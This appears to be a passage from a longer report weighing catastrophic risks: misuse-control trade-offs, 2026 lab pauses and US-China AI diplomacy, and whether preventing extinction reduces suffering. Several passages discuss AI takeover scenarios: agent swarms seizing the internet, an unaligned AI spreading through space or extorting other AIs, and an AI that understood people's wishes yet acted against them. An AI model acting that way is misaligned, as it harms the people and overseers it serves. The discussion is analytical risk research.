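A measure against one of the dangers in that table, such as unaligned AI, can increase another. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* examines disasters that people cause with very powerful AI. He did the study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that aims to prevent extreme suffering in the future, and concludes that many of the risks call for approaches that seem to contradict each other. He gives the example that governments may need more surveillance to catch terrorists who use AI to make weapons, but they can end up using those powers for other purposes, and a temporary surveillance state can become permanent.

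Barnett and Scher's ratings show the same conflict. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a National Project because few people have access to the most powerful systems, but for the same reason they rate the risk of a permanent bad regime as high. Light-Touch gives many people access, so its risk of misuse is higher and its risk of a permanent bad regime is lower. A measure that lowers both risks has to restrict the technology without handing it to a small group that nobody can check.

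Measures against misuse and measures against accidents can also conflict over how much to disclose. To counter deliberate misuse, Chin recommends checking customers and securing models, which often means telling outsiders less. Chin's recommendations against accidents, such as investigating the causes of failures and holding people accountable, require telling outsiders more. Embedded evaluators are a reasonable compromise, because they can examine a secret system without making it public. How well they protect against abuse depends on whom they answer to. If a government chose all the evaluators, it could use them to control the companies, while companies that chose their own could use them for advertising.

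Inspecting large data centres also threatens ordinary people less than reading their messages does, because few of them own thousands of advanced chips. This is a reason to prefer hardware checks to mass surveillance as long as dangerous AI systems need that many chips.

Martin considers war the biggest of the threats he examined, more serious than terrorism or dictatorship, because it has often put new technology to destructive use and has clear routes to catastrophe. His scores, which he describes as initial intuitions, exclude takeover by AI itself, so they cannot show that war is more dangerous than unaligned AI. They do support counting the risk of war against any plan to control misuse.

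### Whether fear of AI brought rivals together in 2026

The year 2026 offers a first test of whether shared danger produces cooperation. In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm than July's could take over the whole internet. He called his goal "pacing the frontier", a phrase he linked to an open letter of the same name. Altman replied that he agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, also expressed support. President Trump was sceptical.

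The pauses are better evidence than letters and statements of support, because a company gives something up when it stops training, while signers give up little. But each company acted alone, without making its pause depend on the other's or letting the other check it. They also disagree about who should enforce common rules. Amodei wants a public authority that can block dangerous models, while Altman and Brockman left the government's role open.

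The companies' restraint was also limited. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both kept releasing leading models, and that Anthropic launched two in November, the same month it postponed training its next one. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slower progress benefits the laboratories financially, since each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, the pauses are weaker evidence of fear than they appear.

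The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic objection that a company racing to lead draws the others into racing. Amodei admits this tension, but says that a leading company pulls others towards better practices more strongly than a company behind it, which can still do so to some extent. His evidence that good practices spread comes mostly from recruitment, and it does not settle which effect is larger.

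The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, comes closest to a joint commitment (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei thinks its measures are similar to those he advocates. The accord is voluntary and includes no Chinese company, so at most it can reduce racing among American developers.

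Relations between the US and Chinese governments are the harder test. In mid-September, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) observed that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping. A few days later, officials held a first exchange on AI during trade talks (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

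They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. A researcher at the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's advice. The account from China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should together keep AI under human control.

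On the day they met, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The American chip rules had become stricter three days earlier. Three days after the meeting, Alexandr Wang, co-author of the deterrence proposal and now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could hardly stay in control of a far more capable superintelligence. Fear of AI was widespread by then, but neither government had accepted a limit on its own AI development or let the other inspect anything.

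Even the AI talks may owe less to fear of AI than they seem to. The two leaders had already met in May, mainly over trade, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI among the results of their earlier meetings, along with tariff cuts and an extended trade truce. Better relations may have made the AI talks possible, rather than the other way round. If fear of AI were the main cause, the two governments would probably have made their largest concessions on AI, but they have made almost none.

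The incident channel could still prevent a disaster, for example if one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks and the first country's government had to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But a channel helps only if both sides keep it open when relations are at their worst. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have made only limited use of it since. Their armed forces held the first meeting of a new group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

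## What remains after each catastrophe, and what prevention is worth

What remained after human extinction would depend on the cause. After a pathogen, most birds, forests and insects would survive, but nothing would be left that could build a city or a rocket. After an unaligned AI, the system would remain, able to use the world's factories and computers. This difference affects how much preventing each disaster is worth, even if the two are equally likely.

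### With and without a successor

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other life to survive human extinction unless the cause is a cosmic disaster, certain kinds of nanotechnology or an unaligned AI. The Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, during which another species could develop technology and eventually settle space. In the comments on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), William MacAskill calls this probable. The history of life offers little support for his view, since animals have existed for more than 500 million years and only one species has developed technology as advanced as radio. Mirror bacteria would lower the odds further, because they might kill many other animals too.

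An unaligned AI would not need millions of years to evolve, and it might spread to other planets and stars for energy and raw materials. It might also create enormous numbers of digital minds, as workers or as characters in simulations of history. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, fears that many of these minds would suffer because the AI had no reason to care. Nobody knows whether software can feel anything, but he thinks the numbers could be so large that even a 5 percent chance that it can would matter a great deal.

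Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly every moral view would prefer a future shaped by human values to one shaped by an AI with arbitrary goals. Yet some people expect even humanity's own future in space to contain more bad than good. For them, the value of preventing extinction depends on what would replace humanity. Suppose that the human future would contain an amount S of suffering, that another civilisation would follow human extinction with probability p, and that it would cause x times as much suffering as people would. The expected suffering after extinction is then p × x × S, which is more than S only if

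x > 1/p

If p is 10 percent after a pandemic, the newcomers would have to be more than ten times as bad as humans for preventing the pandemic to reduce suffering. After an AI takeover, p is close to 1, so the AI would only have to be slightly worse than humans. This is the main reason a pessimist about the future might work on AI and ignore pathogens. But one critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who uses this condition, tentatively guesses that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than people. If so, preventing an AI takeover would not reduce suffering either.

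### When some people survive

Since a pandemic or nuclear war would probably leave survivors, its long-run harm depends mostly on whether they rebuild. Gloor estimates a chance of about 80 to 93 percent that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space. He had no study to draw on, so he relied on conversations with people who had looked into the question, especially at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The survivors' descendants would have less easily accessible coal and oil, but they would have plenty of time. He thinks most of the remaining doubt comes from the rare catastrophe that kills everyone outright, rather than from the chance that survivors never recover.

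Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. A catastrophe that humanity recovers from would only cause a delay, so it might seem to have no lasting importance.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give two reasons to think otherwise. States short of resources after a catastrophe might race to build advanced AI and take fewer precautions. The new civilisation might also have worse values. Beckstead considers the present period of social progress unusually promising, and since nobody fully understands what drives it, nobody can be sure it would resume. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful, and thinks a civilisation that rebuilt would recover most of the good humanity could have done.

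Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly calculate, from guessed quantities, that such work also prevents enough smaller catastrophes to add about 50 percent to the long-run benefit of preventing extinction. In the forecasting tournament, the superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen 79 times as likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors as to cause extinction. At that ratio, preventing the catastrophes with survivors would be worth about half as much as preventing extinction even if each one permanently destroyed only 0.6 percent of the future's value.

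Brauner and Grosse-Holz exclude AI from this argument because they expect most AI disasters to end in extinction. The superforecasters disagreed, but they still considered an AI catastrophe with survivors only 4.6 times as likely as extinction from AI. Each such catastrophe would have to destroy about 11 percent of the future's value to add the same half to the value of prevention. A loss that large is possible because survivors of an AI takeover might have to live under the system indefinitely, whereas survivors of a plague can rebuild.

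The critic replies that many defenders of extinction work give pandemics and nuclear war a lower priority than AI precisely because these would probably leave survivors, so they should not then claim credit for preventing disasters with survivors. The most efficient way to prevent extinction is also unlikely to be the most efficient way to prevent smaller catastrophes. For example, a refuge for a few thousand people could save the species while doing nothing for the billions outside. A vaccine that arrived after six months could save billions without improving the odds against a pathogen able to kill everyone. These objections reduce the credit extinction work deserves for preventing smaller catastrophes but don't eliminate it, since early detection and respirators help in both cases.

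### Putting suffering first

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed so far. Suffering on that scale could occur even in a future where most beings were happy. If there were 10 trillion beings and 99 percent were very happy, the other 1 percent would still number 100 billion, about twelve times the number of people alive today. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might call that future wonderful, while someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might think it worse than an empty universe.

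Gloor writes for people with the second view. He points out that indifference and competition can cause large-scale suffering, as cruelty can. Factory farming is his example of indifference. If a civilisation with the same habits spread to other stars, the suffering could grow with it. A pathogen that killed everyone would prevent that suffering, along with everything good that people might have done, whereas an unaligned AI would probably spread through space itself.

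He concludes from this that reducing extinction risk from pathogens and nuclear war is a doubtful project for people mainly concerned with suffering. He bases this partly on the claim that preventing all such catastrophes would make the settlement of space 10 to 20 percent more likely. That range should start at 7 percent, because if 80 to 93 percent of these catastrophes only delay settlement, 7 to 20 percent prevent it. More importantly, this is the chance that settlement never happens *given* a catastrophe, so he should have multiplied it by the chance that a catastrophe occurs.

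The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war and for natural and engineered pathogens add up to 5.8 percent by 2100. Multiplying that by 7 to 20 percent gives an increase of only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, even if humanity would otherwise be certain to settle space. Gloor's figure would be about right only if a catastrophe were almost certain to happen first.

The correction makes the effect much smaller, but it doesn't settle whether prevention is good or bad on his view. Preventing a catastrophe also spares the world whatever extra suffering a damaged civilisation would cause after it recovered, and this benefit likewise arises only if the catastrophe would have happened. Let r be the chance of recovery, and k the suffering that the recovered civilisation would cause as a multiple of what the present one would. A catastrophe then leads to r × k times the suffering expected without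 it, so prevention reduces suffering if

k > 1/r

For an r of 93 percent, k must be above 1.08, and for 80 percent it must be above 1.25. Prevention therefore comes out ahead if the recovered civilisation would be more than 8 to 25 percent worse than ours, depending on r. Gloor thinks it would more likely than not be worse, but tentatively judges that the difference would not be enough. Nobody can predict to within 25 percent how a civilisation that rebuilds itself over centuries would behave, so his numbers support calling prevention work doubtful but not harmful.

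He is less favourable to measures that only make recovery more likely, and refuges are an obvious candidate for this group. He thinks such measures would make people more likely to settle space, but after a collapse that had probably made them less careful. Stores of food, or ways of growing it without sunlight, might instead just speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, and a society that rebuilds from a higher starting point might also be safer.

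Alignment work fares better, because an AI that cared about suffering would avoid causing most of it, even when that somewhat hindered its other goals. Gloor worries most about a near miss, an AI that is almost aligned. A system with no interest in conscious beings has little reason to create them except as tools, but one that tried to create as many happy minds as possible and misunderstood happiness could fill the universe with misery. An AI might also serve a hateful ideology, or overlook simple digital minds that its makers never thought of. An unaligned AI might threaten to torture such minds to extort resources from an AI that cared about them.

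He therefore prefers systems that people can still correct, and thinks early designs should not try to capture human values completely. He expects alignment work to be neutral or slightly good for people focused on suffering if researchers pay little attention to near misses, and very good if they take great care. He is more confident about policies that prevent an arms race, and thinks almost everyone has reason to support them.

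Counting the welfare of wild animals could reverse this ranking. If most of them have lives that are bad overall, which is very uncertain, a catastrophe that killed only humans might be the worst case, because humans are the only species that could help them. Matthew Rendall makes this point in reply to Hutchinson and notes that it would favour work on pandemics over AI. The argument depends on people choosing to help, and today even many committed vegans object to interfering with nature.

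### Why nobody should bring extinction closer

Gloor and the critic both deny that these arguments justify trying to end humanity. Besides a general duty to reduce suffering, people have duties to each other, and killing billions of people who want to live would violate those duties on an unmatched scale. Hardly any moral view welcomes extinction. Someone persuaded by one controversial theory should allow for being wrong and look for ways to reduce suffering that people with other values can accept.

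The plan would also fail by its own standard. On Gloor's figures, humanity would recover from at least four in five large biological or nuclear catastrophes, probably with worse politics and less trust. Trying to cause extinction would therefore most likely produce the kind of world that people who want to reduce suffering most want to avoid. The critic adds that even the attempt would disgrace their cause. David Pearce, a philosopher who holds that preventing suffering matters most, argues that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of other animals.

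### How the ranking of measures changes

Someone who cares only about people now alive has no reason to give the last survivors' deaths extra weight. Such a person would rank the risks by expected deaths, which gives a different order from ranking them by the chance of extinction. The superforecasters' figures imply about 45 million expected deaths from AI by 2100, 38 million from nuclear war, 8 million from natural pathogens and 7 million from engineered ones. These estimates assume that each catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people, the minimum under the tournament's definition.

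AI is 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause human extinction. By expected deaths it is about six times as dangerous, and nuclear war comes close behind. Extinction accounts for two-thirds of the expected deaths from AI but only a ninth of those from engineered pathogens. For people now alive, the value of biological measures therefore depends mainly on how well they work in pandemics that most people survive.

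| Measure | Main concern: people now alive | Main concern: a large, flourishing future | Main concern: preventing suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | High | High | High if it guards against near misses |
| Slowing the AI race | High, less the cost of delaying new medicines | High | High |
| Early detection, respirators, vaccines | High | High if they also work against the worst pathogens | Doubtful |
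| Refuges and help with rebuilding | Low | High | Doubtful, possibly harmful |
| Preventing a permanent dictatorship | Medium | High | High |

These readers disagree most about refuges. Refuges save few of the people alive today, could save everything that matters to someone who values a large future, and might increase later suffering. The readers disagree least about work to slow the AI race, so it suits a donor who is unsure which view is right.

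Such a donor might instead want to keep humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Gloor considers this argument weak for anyone worried about suffering, as do Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Descendants wise enough to decide against settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it humanely. Keeping the choice open does not help in the worst futures, where careless or cruel people, or an indifferent AI, make the decision.

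### The move away from extinction

Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most, used to concentrate on extinction because it is plainly permanent. In May 2026, Hutchinson observed that many had turned to dangers that humanity would survive, above all a small group using AI to seize extreme power. In a survey MacAskill ran that February, participants at a meeting on existential security ranked that danger first, unaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, so the survey only illustrates the shift.

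*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues against Bostrom's rule that someone acting for the good of all should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. But different groups might divide up space and use their shares well or badly, so the future could have many values in between. Decisions made this century about digital minds, world government or the ownership of other star systems could also become permanent, because an AI can copy itself exactly and keep enforcing the same constitution for as long as it runs.

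In the paper's main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Someone following Bostrom's rule would still accept it. Someone who cares only about people now alive might also accept it, because a 1 percent chance of killing 8.2 billion people means 82 million expected deaths. The figures are invented, and if the risk of extinction were above 5 percent, accepting would have the higher expected value.

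The paper also considers the view that only extinction has lasting effects. It argues that even this view would not favour alignment research, because an AI that killed everyone would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. MacAskill takes the point further in his comments on Hutchinson's essay. He puts the chance that some event before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1 percent, and the chance that some event meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation above 50 percent. The first figure relies on another species replacing humanity after a pandemic, and on counting an AI as Earth-originating life, so it does not imply that human extinction is unlikely.

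Hutchinson gives more practical reasons for the shift. Language models understand what people want better than researchers had expected ten years earlier, so alignment looks easier. AI has advanced slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. She also thinks the American government is less able to restrain such people than it was. MacAskill adds that work on AI safety still gets perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on preventing AI-enabled seizures of power, so an extra person may achieve more in the smaller field.

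The attack on Hugging Face two months later weakened Hutchinson's first reason by showing that an AI system can understand what people want and still do something else. Neither her point about the speed of progress nor MacAskill's point about neglect depends on alignment being easy.

Hutchinson doubts that people today can predictably influence anything about the very distant future except whether humanity survives. One reader replied that preventing extinction has the same problem, because if the risk stayed high, prevention would only delay extinction. Survival now has effects over millions of years only if something later makes humanity safe, and the usual proposal is settling many star systems. But if settlement protects people from extinction, it might also protect their institutions and values, including bad ones, from change.

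She ends by giving somewhat more priority than before to risks that would leave people alive, but worries that she is partly following fashion. Others have moved the opposite way. Pivotal, which trains researchers, has started a fellowship in defence against biological threats. One of its staff describes the fellowship as more singularly focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects.
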